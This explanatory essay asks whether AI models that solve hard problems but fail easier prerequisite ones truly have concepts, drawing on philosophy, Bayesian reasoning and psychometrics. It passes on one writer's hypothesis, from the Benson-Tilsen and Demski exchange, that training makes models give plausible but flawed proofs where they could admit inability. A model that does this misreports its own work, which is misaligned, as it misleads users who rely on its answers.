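# Consistency across simple and complex tasks as a test of understanding

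## What is the difference between having a concept and having a set of habits?

Teachers, psychologists and AI evaluators commonly judge understanding by counting correct answers to a set of problems. A stricter test is consistency across simple and complex tasks, which checks whether a solver who gets a hard problem right also gets right the easier problems that rest on the same concept. This test matters for AI because some systems solve difficult problems but fail easier ones that seem to need the same knowledge. One interpretation is that these systems have learned many separate links between questions and answers, with no concept behind them. Whether that interpretation is correct depends partly on what it means to have a concept, which philosophers were debating decades before these systems existed.

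Two pupils, Ruth and Peter, hand in the same worksheet of two-digit additions with every answer right. Ruth understands place value. She knows that the 4 in 47 stands for four tens, and that ten units make one ten. To add 47 and 38, she adds 7 and 8, writes down the 5, carries the ten, and then adds the tens (4, 3 and the carried 1) to get 85. Peter has memorized the worksheet. When he sees "47 + 38", he recalls "85" as he might recall the capital of France.

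Nobody could tell Ruth and Peter apart from the worksheet, but a few more questions would show the difference. If the teacher asks for 347 + 238, Ruth works through one more column and gets 585, while Peter has no memorized answer to give. If the teacher asks what must be added to 47 to make 85, Ruth subtracts or counts up. Peter memorized the sum for each pair of numbers, so he can't answer unless he can also search his memory by sum. Spotting a wrong sum is a less reliable test than it seems. Peter will reject 47 + 38 = 75 because he remembers a different answer, but he can't explain that somebody forgot to carry the ten. If 52 + 29 was not on the worksheet, he also can't tell that 71 is wrong. Finally, the teacher can ask for 7 + 8, which Ruth worked out on her way to 85 but Peter may never have learned.

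### The terms

Ruth has a *structured concept*, a single body of knowledge that a solver draws on in every task where the concept applies. Peter has a collection of *habitual associations*, which are learned links from a familiar kind of question to a familiar kind of answer. These links may not carry over to other questions about the same concept.

A *prerequisite task* is a simpler task that requires only some of the steps or knowledge that a harder task requires. For anyone who adds in columns, 7 + 8 is a prerequisite task of 47 + 38. If Peter gets 47 + 38 right and 7 + 8 wrong, he shows a *hard-to-easy inconsistency*, which means that he solves a harder task but fails one of its prerequisite tasks. His failure on 347 + 238 is also evidence against his understanding of addition, but of a different kind, because that sum is harder than the ones he can do.

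Ruth will sometimes get a sum wrong too. Linguists and psychologists therefore separate *competence*, what a solver knows or is able to do, from *performance*, what the solver does on a given occasion. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn give a practical reason for this in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). People often do better when they have more time, stronger motivation, or pencil and paper, presumably because such help eases the demands on memory and attention without changing what they know. If Ruth is tired and writes 75 instead of 85, a rest and a sheet of paper should help her get the right answer, but they won't help Peter with a pair he never memorised.

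Critics can fairly worry that this distinction excuses any failure. Fodor and Pylyshyn's opponents pointed out that people can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and took this as a reason to doubt that speakers have an unlimited grasp of nested sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, which also puts clauses inside clauses. The reply is persuasive because following the rhyme uses the same knowledge but puts less load on memory. An appeal to competence needs a second task of this kind to be more than an excuse.

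A language model is an AI system trained to predict text and usually trained further to answer questions. A reasoning model is a language model also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, much as Ruth writes down the ten she carries. These steps are not enough to show whether the model has the concept, because a model, like a pupil, could memorize what a worked solution looks like.

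### Abilities that come in families

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a condition on thinking that captures the contrast between Ruth and Peter. His *generality constraint*, set out in 1982, holds that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G. He pictured each thought as the point where two series meet. One keeps the property and varies the object (*a* is F, *b* is F, *c* is F), and the other keeps the object and varies the property (*a* is F, *a* is G, *a* is H). Suppose Ruth can think that 47 is odd and that 38 is less than 40. By Evans's condition, she can also think that 47 is less than 40. That thought is false, but she can have it without believing it, and checking a wrong sum largely means considering something false. For Peter, "47 + 38" works as a single cue, with no parts that he can use elsewhere.

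Evans took concepts to be abilities, while many others take them to be symbols in the mind. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Concepts* (2005) treats these as two of three main positions. The third is that concepts are abstract objects, such as the meanings of words. The contrast between the pupils holds on either of the first two views, since one can describe Ruth as having a stored representation of place value or a set of connected skills. But the ability view risks being circular. A review of Evans's book in the *London Review of Books* noted that the claim has content only if one can describe the ability otherwise than as "whatever one needs in order to make such judgments". Place value meets this demand fairly well, because one can state the rule about tens and units without mentioning any particular sum, and then predict which sums a pupil who knows it should get right.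 It is less obvious that anyone could do the same for irony.

Philosophers disagree about how strict the constraint should be. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, show that Evans's wording leaves open what counts as being able to have a thought, what having it involves, and which other thoughts must come with it, and how many. Reading all three strictly makes the constraint implausible even for ordinary people, while reading all three laxly makes it trivial. For instance, someone who can think that two is prime perhaps need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. Evans conceded that the constraint might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". A later paper, *The Generality of Particular Thought*, objects to two arguments for the strong version and defends a weaker one. An examiner therefore can't conclude from a single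 missing answer that a pupil lacks the concept, and somebody has to decide how many missing answers would show it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn called human abilities *systematic*, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. A native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A traveller using a phrase book can learn any phrase without the rest, and so may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that it is raining. Peter's addition worksheet is similar, because any answer on it can be learned without the others.

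The next step is an inference to the best explanation. If speakers stored each sentence as an unbroken whole, nothing would explain why those who know one of the two sentences about John always know the other. If speakers build sentences out of parts according to rules, then anyone who can build one has what they need to build the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the same holds for thoughts, and used this against connectionism, the view that the mind is fundamentally a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Language models are networks of this general kind, so the 1988 argument still comes up in discussions of them.

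They also noted an exception. A person who fails a prerequisite task may be missing a single item and still have the concept. Vocabulary is like a phrase book: a child can learn the word "cat" and never meet "deciduous conifer". Some of arithmetic is learned the same way. Ruth did not derive 7 + 8 = 15 from place value. She learned it along with the other sums of single digits, so she could have a gap at 7 + 8 and still understand how columns and carrying work.

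A solver can be systematic and still be wrong. A pupil who adds each column and never carries will write 715 for 47 + 38, and will make the same mistake whenever a sum requires carrying. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), an early study of how neural networks recombine what they have learned, made the related point that asking whether a model's rules and parts match those of the subject is more informative than asking whether the model is systematic.

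### Why correct answers may not be enough

Suppose Peter memorises all ten thousand sums of two numbers below 100. He now gets both 7 + 8 and 47 + 38 right, and within that range he is perfectly consistent across easy and hard sums, but he still does not understand place value.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case of this, meant to refute the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. The number of conversations that people could type within an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines that a large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible and stores the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and types out its second line. After the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation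 that begins with those three lines and types out the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. The machine always replies sensibly, but in Block's judgment it "has the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers, who thought of every reply in advance.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He did not require that process to resemble the human one. He thought Martians whose minds worked on quite different principles could be fully intelligent, and so could a machine built to learn and solve problems. He objected only to performances that echo someone else's thinking. Another of his examples is a man who seems to hold his own against two chess grandmasters at once but is copying each one's moves against the other.

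One reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, and that its inner workings do not matter. If so, an examiner who studies only answers is at least studying the relevant evidence, whereas on Block's view no set of questions could be sufficient to establish intelligence.

In practice, an examiner can make a lookup table implausible by testing with large numbers. A complete table of sums for numbers of up to three digits has a million entries, and each further digit multiplies that by a hundred. For numbers of up to ten digits it would need a hundred billion billion entries, whereas Ruth manages with a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. If a solver reliably gets randomly chosen ten-digit sums right, a plain lookup table is not a serious explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same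 point, calling "storing all the pairs that define a function" a trick that is unreasonable for any task with large enough memory demands. Many other explanations remain, such as a few dozen shortcuts that each cover some of the cases, and researchers may have to examine the inside of a model to find them.

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) distinguish systematic behavior from an explanation of why it is systematic. They imagine a language with only four sentences, which say that *a* stands in some relation to *a*, *a* to *b*, *b* to *a*, and *b* to *b*. A speaker could store the four as a list and never make a mistake. But if all speakers had all four sentences, the list would not explain why, since it would work equally well with one entry missing. Similarly, Peter's list may happen to contain both 47 + 38 and 38 + 47, whereas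 Ruth's knowledge makes it hard to see how she could solve one but not the other.

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that neural networks have not yet met Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge. Their main evidence comes from one network, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained on small artificial languages and presented in 2023 as an answer to that challenge. The network struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training, and it behaved unsystematically even on many problems like those it was trained on. This is a serious result for the training method, but we can infer little from it about how a large language model of 2026 would do on the same problems.

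### A matter of degree

Ruth and Peter are extreme cases, and most solvers probably fall somewhere between them. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) follows the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley in distinguishing weak from strong systematicity. A weakly systematic learner can handle new combinations as long as it has already seen every part in every position where that part may occur. A strongly systematic learner can also handle a familiar part in a position where it has never seen it. For example, a pupil who has seen the digit 7 in both the units and the tens columns needs only weak systematicity to do new sums with 7 in either column, but one who has seen 7 only in the units needs strong systematicity to handle it in the tens.

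Habits can also develop into something that is hard to distinguish from a concept. Suppose Peter, who has memorised ten thousand sums, tries 362 + 274. He might recall that 62 + 74 is 136 and that 3 + 2 is 5, and write 5136. But suppose he then learns to keep the 36 and carry the 1 to the next block, which gives the correct answer, 636, and does the same with numbers of any length. He is now using place value, with blocks of two digits where Ruth uses single digits. He still relies on his memorised sums, as Ruth relies on 7 + 8 = 15, but he now connects them with one rule that works for every sum he meets.

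People do not always have a single body of knowledge behind a concept either. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* reports that experiments on categorization found no single store of information that people use for all their thinking about a category. Someone thinking about birds may rely on a typical bird, on remembered examples or on a rough theory of what makes an animal a bird, depending on the occasion. By the strict definition, many everyday human concepts are therefore only partly structured. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems* (2023) argues that people's command of language is also only partly systematic, so a model that falls short of full systematicity may still capture much of how language works. The rule for carrying in addition is the same in every column, so an inconsistency in arithmetic is easier to interpret than one in the use of a word like "bird",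 where a competent person may also answer differently from one occasion to the next.

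## Why should success on a hard task imply success on the easier tasks it rests on?

If Peter writes 85 for 47 + 38 but can't say how many tens there are in 47, his teacher will suspect that he never worked the sum out. Critics of AI reason in the same way when a model does advanced mathematics and then stumbles over something elementary. If K stands for the concept in question, their argument runs as follows:

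1. The hard task requires K.
2. Anyone who solves the hard task by using K has K available.
3. K is enough for the easy task.
4. So if a solver fails the easy task, that is evidence that it solved the hard one in some other way.

Taken literally, premise 1 conflicts with the conclusion, because if the hard task requires K, there is no other way to solve it. The premise has to mean the weaker claim that using K is the only likely way to get the hard task right. A failure on the easy task is then a reason to take more seriously the possibility that the hard task was solved without K.

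The argument also depends on what K is. If the hard task is 47 + 38 and the easy one is 7 + 8, K could be the fact that 7 + 8 = 15. That is enough for the easy task, but the hard one doesn't require it, because a pupil can move 3 from the 38 to the 47 and add 50 and 35. If K is place value, practically everyone who hasn't memorised the answer needs it for the hard task, but it isn't enough for 7 + 8, which pupils learn separately. Neither choice makes both premises true. "How many tens are there in 47?" is a better easy question, since place value is enough to answer it and both ways of adding 47 and 38 use it.

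### Prerequisites by logic and prerequisites for people

Some easy tasks are by definition prerequisites of harder ones. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) describes 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals or naming a country's capital city, and 38 composite tasks made by chaining simple operations together. One composite task is to translate an English word into French, put it in capitals and reverse the letters, so "cat" would become "chat", then "CHAT", then "TAHC". Because the researchers built the chains themselves, they know exactly which simple tasks each composite contains.

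"TAHC" is the French word "chat" spelled backwards, so it would be very odd if a solver who gave that answer couldn't translate "cat". It would still be possible, because the solver could have memorised that "cat" goes with "TAHC". The definition of the task settles what a correct answer contains, but not how the solver got there. Some chains of steps also lose information. If the last step were to keep only the first letter, the answer would be "C", and a solver who knew no French could get that by guessing that the French word starts with the same letter as the English one.

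Other prerequisites hold only for people. Schools teach times tables before long multiplication because pupils who don't know the tables get stuck. A computer multiplies in binary and gets ten-digit products right without using a times table. If somebody built a computer that could only multiply this way, we would learn nothing about its multiplication from its failure to recite the seven times table.

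The human order of difficulty seems unlikely to carry over to language models. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares people and models on puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each group of puzzles tests one concept, such as counting. The researchers found no significant correlation between which concepts were hard for people and which were hard for the models. With only 16 groups in the standard set of these puzzles, the researchers could easily have missed a modest correlation, but probably not a strong one.

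*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) notes that models solve challenging problems while often failing "seemingly simpler ones", and its results suggest that these problems do only seem simpler. The researchers tried to predict a problem's difficulty from the internal activity of 60 models, using one difficulty scale based on human judgments and another based on language models' results. When they trained a model further by reinforcement learning, the human scale became easier to predict and the model-based scale became harder. So the two scales measure different things, and a list of "easy" problems based on older models' results may not suit newer models.

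In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues point out that evaluators often give models exams written for people. A short exam can work for people because they tend to misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions (a keystone set) can detect them all. The same exam is valid for a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

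A blog post in reply, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that exams don't work that well for people either, because students memorise definitions and standard types of problem and pass without deep understanding. This is surely true, but it only partly weakens the argument, since an exam is still useful to a teacher if few people pass it without understanding. Premise 1 then becomes the claim that solvers without K seldom succeed at the hard task, though how often they succeed may be very different for models and for pupils.

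### When the solver has the concept and still fails

Someone who used K on the hard task must have had it in some form, but an easy question won't necessarily bring K to mind. For example, most people who can recite the alphabet would stumble if they had to recite it backwards.

Language models have shown a more extreme version of this, called the reversal curse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model that learned "A is B" in training often fails to infer "B is A". It can name a celebrity's parent but can't name the celebrity when given the parent's name. The overview credits the finding to a 2024 paper by Berglund and colleagues, so the models they tested are now old. Still, it is a clear case of a solver that has a fact but can retrieve it from only one direction.

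*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests how something similar could happen with concepts. Drawing on studies of models' internals, it argues that models have internal organisation that can support a kind of understanding, but that, unlike people, they use many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. A hard question might therefore trigger a mechanism that embodies K, while an easy question on the same subject triggers a cruder one. The model would then solve the hard task by using K but still fail the easy one, and the conclusion in step 4 would be false.

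Even so, the model would lack a structured concept, because it didn't use K on the easy task. A critic would be right to say that the model's knowledge isn't unified, but wrong to say that the hard answer was a trick. People who cite these failures often don't say which of the two claims they mean.

Premise 3 can fail as well, because an easy task may demand something besides K. In the grid puzzles on counting, the answer is often a single row or column whose length gives the count. In the "CleanUp" puzzles, the solver must remove a few stray shapes or pixels and then reproduce everything else in the grid. According to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 trailed people on CleanUp by 65.7 percentage points when given the grids as images and by 46.3 points when given them as text. The researchers attribute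 this to the difficulty of producing complex grids. A model could know which pixels to remove and still fail the puzzle by miscopying a row. A fair easy question therefore shouldn't demand anything that the hard one didn't.

### Working out the odds

Every premise has exceptions, so the argument can't prove anything about a solver from one failure. We can still use it to judge how much that failure should change our view of the solver.

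Suppose 1,000 solvers have all got the hard task right, and 800 of them have the concept. Suppose also that a solver with the concept fails a certain easy question with probability 0.02, and a solver without it fails with probability 0.20. (The second figure isn't higher because a solver without the concept may well know the answer to an easy question by habit.) Then 16 of the 800 fail, and so do 40 of the other 200. Only 16 of the 56 who fail have the concept, so one wrong answer lowers the probability that a solver has it from 80% to about 29%.

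The general rule, which is Bayes' theorem in the form that uses odds, is:

odds after the failure = odds before × (probability of failing with the concept ÷ probability of failing without it)

Here the fraction is 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or one tenth, and a tenth of 4 to 1 is 4 to 10.

A correct answer moves the odds much less, because nearly everybody gets easy questions right. Of the 1,000 solvers, 784 with the concept and 160 without it get the easy question right, so the odds that a solver who gets it right has the concept are 4.9 to 1. It therefore takes many correct answers to make up for one failure on an easy question.

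The result is very sensitive to slips. If tiredness, haste or misreading raises the failure rate of solvers who have the concept from 0.02 to 0.10, then 80 of the 800 fail, along with the 40 who lack it. The odds are then 2 to 1 that a solver who fails has the concept. Solvers who lack the concept presumably slip too. If they slip equally often, their failure rate rises from 0.20 to about 0.27, and the odds fall to roughly 3 to 2. Researchers have measured how often competent people fail easy questions, but a model's rate of slips may be quite different.

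A better question can partly make up for this. Suppose that habit doesn't help with the easy question, so solvers without the concept fail it with probability 0.90. If solvers with the concept again fail it with probability 0.02, then after one failure the odds that a solver has the concept are 16 to 180, a probability of about 8%.

Further failures multiply the odds again, provided that they are independent, meaning that for a solver of either kind, failing one question makes failing the next no more likely. With 0.20 as the failure rate of solvers without the concept, the odds of having the concept fall like this:

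| Independent failures | If solvers with the concept fail 2% of the time | If they fail 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 4 to 10 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 25 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 250 | 1 to 2 |

A second failure on the same question is weaker evidence that a solver lacks the concept than a failure on a fresh question. A solver that failed because the wording is misleading will probably fail again, whether or not it has the concept. If the chance of a second failure is 0.8 for solvers with the concept and 0.9 for those without, the odds that the solver has the concept fall from 2 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1, whereas a failure on a fresh question would have brought them to 1 to 1. Repetition does help to rule out a momentary lapse. After that, asking again adds almost nothing, because misleading wording or a single missing fact will produce the same wrong answer every time.

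AI agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions, do repeat themselves in this way. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports repeated runs of four models on 200 questions. On the 36 hardest, a model's runs were consistent with one another in 61 cases, and in 52 of these the model was consistently wrong. The hardest questions were defined as those the models mostly got wrong, so a high share of errors is expected. But the results also show that a model can take the same wrong path repeatedly, so ten wrong runs may provide little more evidence than one. Ten different questions about one rule are more informative. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) uses this design for grid puzzles and finds that models often apply a rule correctly to some of the ten test grids but not all.

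Critics can also distort the odds by reporting failures selectively. Suppose a critic tries a hundred independent easy questions on a model and publishes only one that it got wrong. A solver with the concept and a failure rate of 0.02 will get at least one wrong about 87% of the time, and a solver without the concept almost certainly will. Learning that a failure exists therefore lowers the odds that the model has the concept only from 4 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1. To learn more, we need to know how many questions the critic tried and how many the model got wrong. In a hundred questions, we would expect two failures from a solver with the concept and twenty from one without it.

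### The exchange between Benson-Tilsen and Demski

For language models, most of these probabilities are guesses, and people who agree about the failures can still disagree about what those failures mean. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) is a debate between Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, two writers on AI risk, about how soon AI might have human-like general intelligence. Demski first put the chance of this happening within about five years at 50% or more, then lowered it to roughly 30%. Benson-Tilsen thought it very unlikely in that time. Much of their argument was about what a model's successes show.

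Benson-Tilsen compares a model with an imaginary person who can do everything the model can, and says the person would do far better on new kinds of task. Demski agrees, arguing that somebody who knew everything current models know would not only be an expert in many fields but would also combine them to draw new conclusions. New tasks aren't always easier than familiar ones, so this comparison covers more than hard-to-easy inconsistency. But it relies on the same reasoning, that certain achievements come with other abilities in a person but not in the model.

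Benson-Tilsen had made the point about concepts in an earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). His example is category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. If a person says certain things about it, we can infer that they have a feel for the objects involved. They will recognise the same structure in a new setting, and if we add or remove a property, they will have some sense of what still holds. He calls this a "broken inference" when the speaker is a language model. He thinks it breaks because developers optimise models for tasks that are quick, easy to score and rich in examples, while the best signs of real understanding take a long time to show and are hard to score.

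He thinks models have "fixed, partial concepts with fixed, partial understanding", not that they have merely memorised their answers. Models can combine these concepts in new ways, within limits, but can't reshape them to fit a new context. Such concepts fall somewhere between structured concepts and habitual associations, where premise 2 is weakest.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks that people drew only half the lesson from the success of language models. They rightly concluded that the models were surprisingly intelligent, but they should also have concluded that the tasks needed less general intelligence than everybody had thought. This is a criticism of premise 1. Suppose the odds that a model has the concept start out even, and we believe that solvers with the concept succeed at the hard task 80% of the time and solvers without it 20%. A success then raises the odds to 4 to 1. If we discover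 that solvers without the concept actually succeed 40% of the time, the same success raises the odds only to 2 to 1. If solvers with the concept fail an easy question 2% of the time and solvers without it 20%, one such failure then lowers the odds to 1 to 5.

Demski accepts much of this. He had expected fluent conversation to come with more "actual understanding" than it did. In long discussions of category theory, he used a model as an interactive textbook and found no flaw in its explanations, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply that knowledge in a slightly new way. He compares it to a student who has memorised the textbook but done none of the exercises. When he asked models to prove new theorems, they typically produced a plausible proof with an elementary error, usually assuming what they were supposed to prove. Newer versions made the same errors in places that were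 harder to spot. These are one user's impressions of models from mid-2025 and earlier, and he had not yet tried the category theory questions on reasoning models.

Demski differs from Benson-Tilsen mainly over the cause of the failures, and he has several rival explanations. One is that training gives models a strong incentive to do what the user asks instead of saying that they can't. A model that has to deliver a proof becomes a "clever arguer", even though it understands well enough what a valid step looks like. Another is that models answer too quickly, because that is how knowledgeable people seem to answer, and would do better if they reasoned step by step. Both explanations raise the probability that a model with the concept will fail, as slips do in the calculation, so they weaken the evidence that a failing model lacks the concept. Both are testable. If haste is the cause, reasoning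 in more steps should remove the errors. Demski was a little pessimistic about this, since faulty proofs had persisted in the reasoning models he had used.

Demski's third explanation is size. Larger models generally learn more from the same amount of data, so a model that is still small compared with a human brain might do well on textbook examples and badly elsewhere, and a larger one might not have this problem. Unlike the first two, this explanation doesn't suggest that the model has the concept now. If it is right, the critic's diagnosis is correct for today's model but may be wrong for a larger successor.

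Demski also worries that critics keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. He asked whether a set of test questions about analogies could check Benson-Tilsen's claims. Benson-Tilsen replied that such tests favour short, stereotyped tasks with clear scoring, and so miss what matters most. He may be right, but that view makes his position harder to test. He did predict that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own. When a reader later asked whether AI solutions to some of Paul Erdős's unsolved problems had changed his mind, he said they had changed it very little, because proving something new is a broader achievement than inventing a concept that others want to use.

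Another reader objected to Demski's remark that GPT-4 did very well on a school mathematics exam and still got basic arithmetic wrong. The reader wrote that this is true of everybody, so such mistakes mean little unless someone shows that models make them at different times or for different reasons than people do. Demski replied that the pattern does look different, because he thought models' arithmetic collapsed at around eight digits, while people's error rates rise slowly as the numbers get longer. He said that he hadn't tested this properly, and that the pattern might become more human as models approach the size of a brain. We would expect a slow rise if people's errors are slips. Someone who adds in columns and gets one column in a hundred wrong will get about 92% of eight-digit sums right and about 90% of ten-digit ones.

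## How is consistency between hard and easy tasks measured?

Demski's claim about eight-digit sums was a guess. To check it, someone has to decide which questions count as easier, give the solver both kinds, and work out how often the results conflict. A list of a model's mistakes would not be enough. Exam designers faced this problem long before language models existed, and some AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

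### Questions on a ladder

In 1944 the sociologist Louis Guttman described an ideal test in which anyone who passes a question also passes every easier one. A pupil's total score would then show exactly which questions they got right, because four out of six could only mean the four easiest. Real answers seldom fit this pattern exactly. A *Guttman error* is a pair of questions where the solver passes the harder one and fails the easier one.

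Here are four pupils' answers to six questions, with question 1 the easiest and question 6 the hardest:

| Pupil | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Score | Guttman errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 4 | 0 |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 4 | 2 |
| C | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 | 8 |
| D | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 2 | 3 |

B passed question 6 but failed questions 4 and 5, which makes two errors. C failed the two easiest questions and passed the other four, which makes eight errors, the most possible with four right answers out of six. A, B and C have the same score, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

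*TopicResponse* (2016), a paper on measuring students' skills in online courses, gives B's pattern as an example of a lucky guess and D's as an example of careless mistakes. Both explanations are plausible, but the table doesn't show whether either is correct. B may instead have had a lesson on the subject of question 6 the day before.

An error count also treats all pairs alike, although failing a very easy question is more surprising than failing one of medium difficulty. Later statistics correct for this by comparing each answer with the probability, p, that a solver of that ability would get it right. One of them, called outfit, averages a value for each answer, which for a wrong answer is p ÷ (1 − p). A failure on a question with p = 0.95 contributes 19, and a failure on one with p = 0.6 contributes 1.5. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) lists some uses of such *person-fit* statistics,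 including detecting exam fraud and careless survey answers.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, applied this kind of analysis to 71 language models and 1,100 multiple-choice medical questions, of which they kept 645 after screening. They estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, then checked whether each model's accuracy fell as the questions got harder. GPT-5, which ranked first overall, declined steadily to 65.8% on the hardest questions. But codex-mini got 88.5% of the easiest group right and 98.1% of the next group. The difference may be only five questions, since 46 and 51 correct out of 52 would give these percentages. Among the 15 weakest models, four did better on some harder group than on an easier one. One of the four scored 9.6% on easy questions and 13.7% on medium ones. Random guessing would probably have done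 as well. Some of the failures may also have been formatting errors, because the researchers counted any reply other than a single letter as wrong.

A more basic reason not to read these results as hard-to-easy inconsistency is that Guttman's ladder orders tasks by pass rate alone. If fewer people know the capital of Bhutan than can spell "necessary", then someone who knows the capital but can't spell the word makes a Guttman error, even though the tasks are unrelated. Similarly, a model may know a rare disease but not a common one.

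The order of difficulty also depends on whose pass rates the examiner uses. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, the researchers predicted difficulty ratings based on people's results on competition mathematics much more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.88) than ratings based on language models' results on school word problems (0.58). They think the model-based ratings may simply be noisier. The two sets contained different problems, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the ratings. Still, an examiner who orders questions by models' results should probably expect some of the order to be noise.

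### Knowledge spaces

In 1985, Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne replaced the ladder with a network of prerequisites. Their theory describes a learner by a *knowledge state*, the set of questions the learner has mastered. The *knowledge space* is the set of all states the prerequisites allow.

Pupils who add in columns might be asked four questions: 7 + 8, the number of tens in 47, 47 + 38, and 347 + 238. If they need the first two for the third, and the third for the fourth, only six of the 16 possible sets of right answers are knowledge states: none, only the first, only the second, the first two, the first three, and all four. A pupil may learn about tens before or after learning 7 + 8, and neither order is a mistake. On a single scale from easy to hard, one of these two orders would produce a Guttman error. A pupil who gets 47 + 38 right and 7 + 8 wrong has a set of right answers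 outside the knowledge space.

Teachers can use a knowledge space to decide what a pupil should learn next. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) checks language models' teaching advice against the tasks whose prerequisites the pupil has already mastered. In our example, the one suitable next task for a pupil who knows only 7 + 8 is the question about tens. The benchmark tests models as tutors, and a model could give good advice about prerequisite tasks that it fails itself.

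Examiners can also use the theory to shorten exams. If a pupil gets 347 + 238 right, the examiner can skip the other three questions and assume the pupil would get them right too. A language model taking such an exam would get credit for easy questions it was never asked. Later versions of the theory allow for lucky guesses and careless errors, but they still assume that anyone who has mastered a harder task has also mastered its prerequisites, which is the point in dispute for language models.

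### The consistency score

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, built a benchmark called ConsisEval to test that assumption. Each item pairs an easy question with a harder one. The researchers took the easy questions from public collections: 298 school mathematics problems that need three steps, 164 programming problems, and 270 instructions with one requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit. GPT-4 wrote several harder versions of each, and human annotators picked the best one and corrected it where necessary.

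The annotators had to make sure that each easy question was a prerequisite task of its harder version. In one pair, John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and the easy question is how many bedrooms there are. In the hard version, each bedroom also has two windows, and the question is how many windows there are. The obvious method is to find that there are six bedrooms and double that. But a solver can also find that each house has six windows and double that, without counting all the bedrooms. So even here the solver doesn't need the easy answer, although both methods use the same simple multiplication.

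A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so the researchers estimated the probability of a right answer for each question. For smaller models, they collected 20 answers per question and took the share that was right. For larger models, where each answer costs more, they collected three answers and stopped if at least one was right. Otherwise they continued until they got a right answer or reached 20 answers. The estimate was again the share of right answers, so four wrong answers followed by a right one gives 1/5. Stopping early saves money but overstates low probabilities. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right, the estimate will average about 18%.

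For pair number i, let a<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the model gets the easy question right and b<sub>i</sub> the probability that it gets the hard one right. The consistency score is:

CS = (sum of all a<sub>i</sub> × b<sub>i</sub>) ÷ (sum of all b<sub>i</sub>)

The model answers the two questions independently, so multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that it gets both right. CS is therefore an average of the model's results on the easy questions, with each pair weighted by the model's chance of solving the hard question. A pair doesn't count if the model never solves its hard question. The potemkin rate of Mancoridis and colleagues is a similar measure, conditional on correct answers about a concept's definition.

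Suppose that three models face the same four pairs. All three have probabilities of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 on the hard questions and average 0.7 on the easy ones, but they differ in which easy questions they get right:

| Model | Probabilities on the easy questions | CS | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Y | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Z | 0.4, 0.4, 1, 1 | 0.52 | −1 |

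For X, the products a<sub>i</sub> × b<sub>i</sub> are 0.8, 0.8, 0.08 and 0.08, which add up to 1.76. The hard probabilities add up to 2, so CS is 1.76 / 2 = 0.88. Z does best on the easy questions whose harder versions it usually fails, and worst on those whose harder versions it usually solves.

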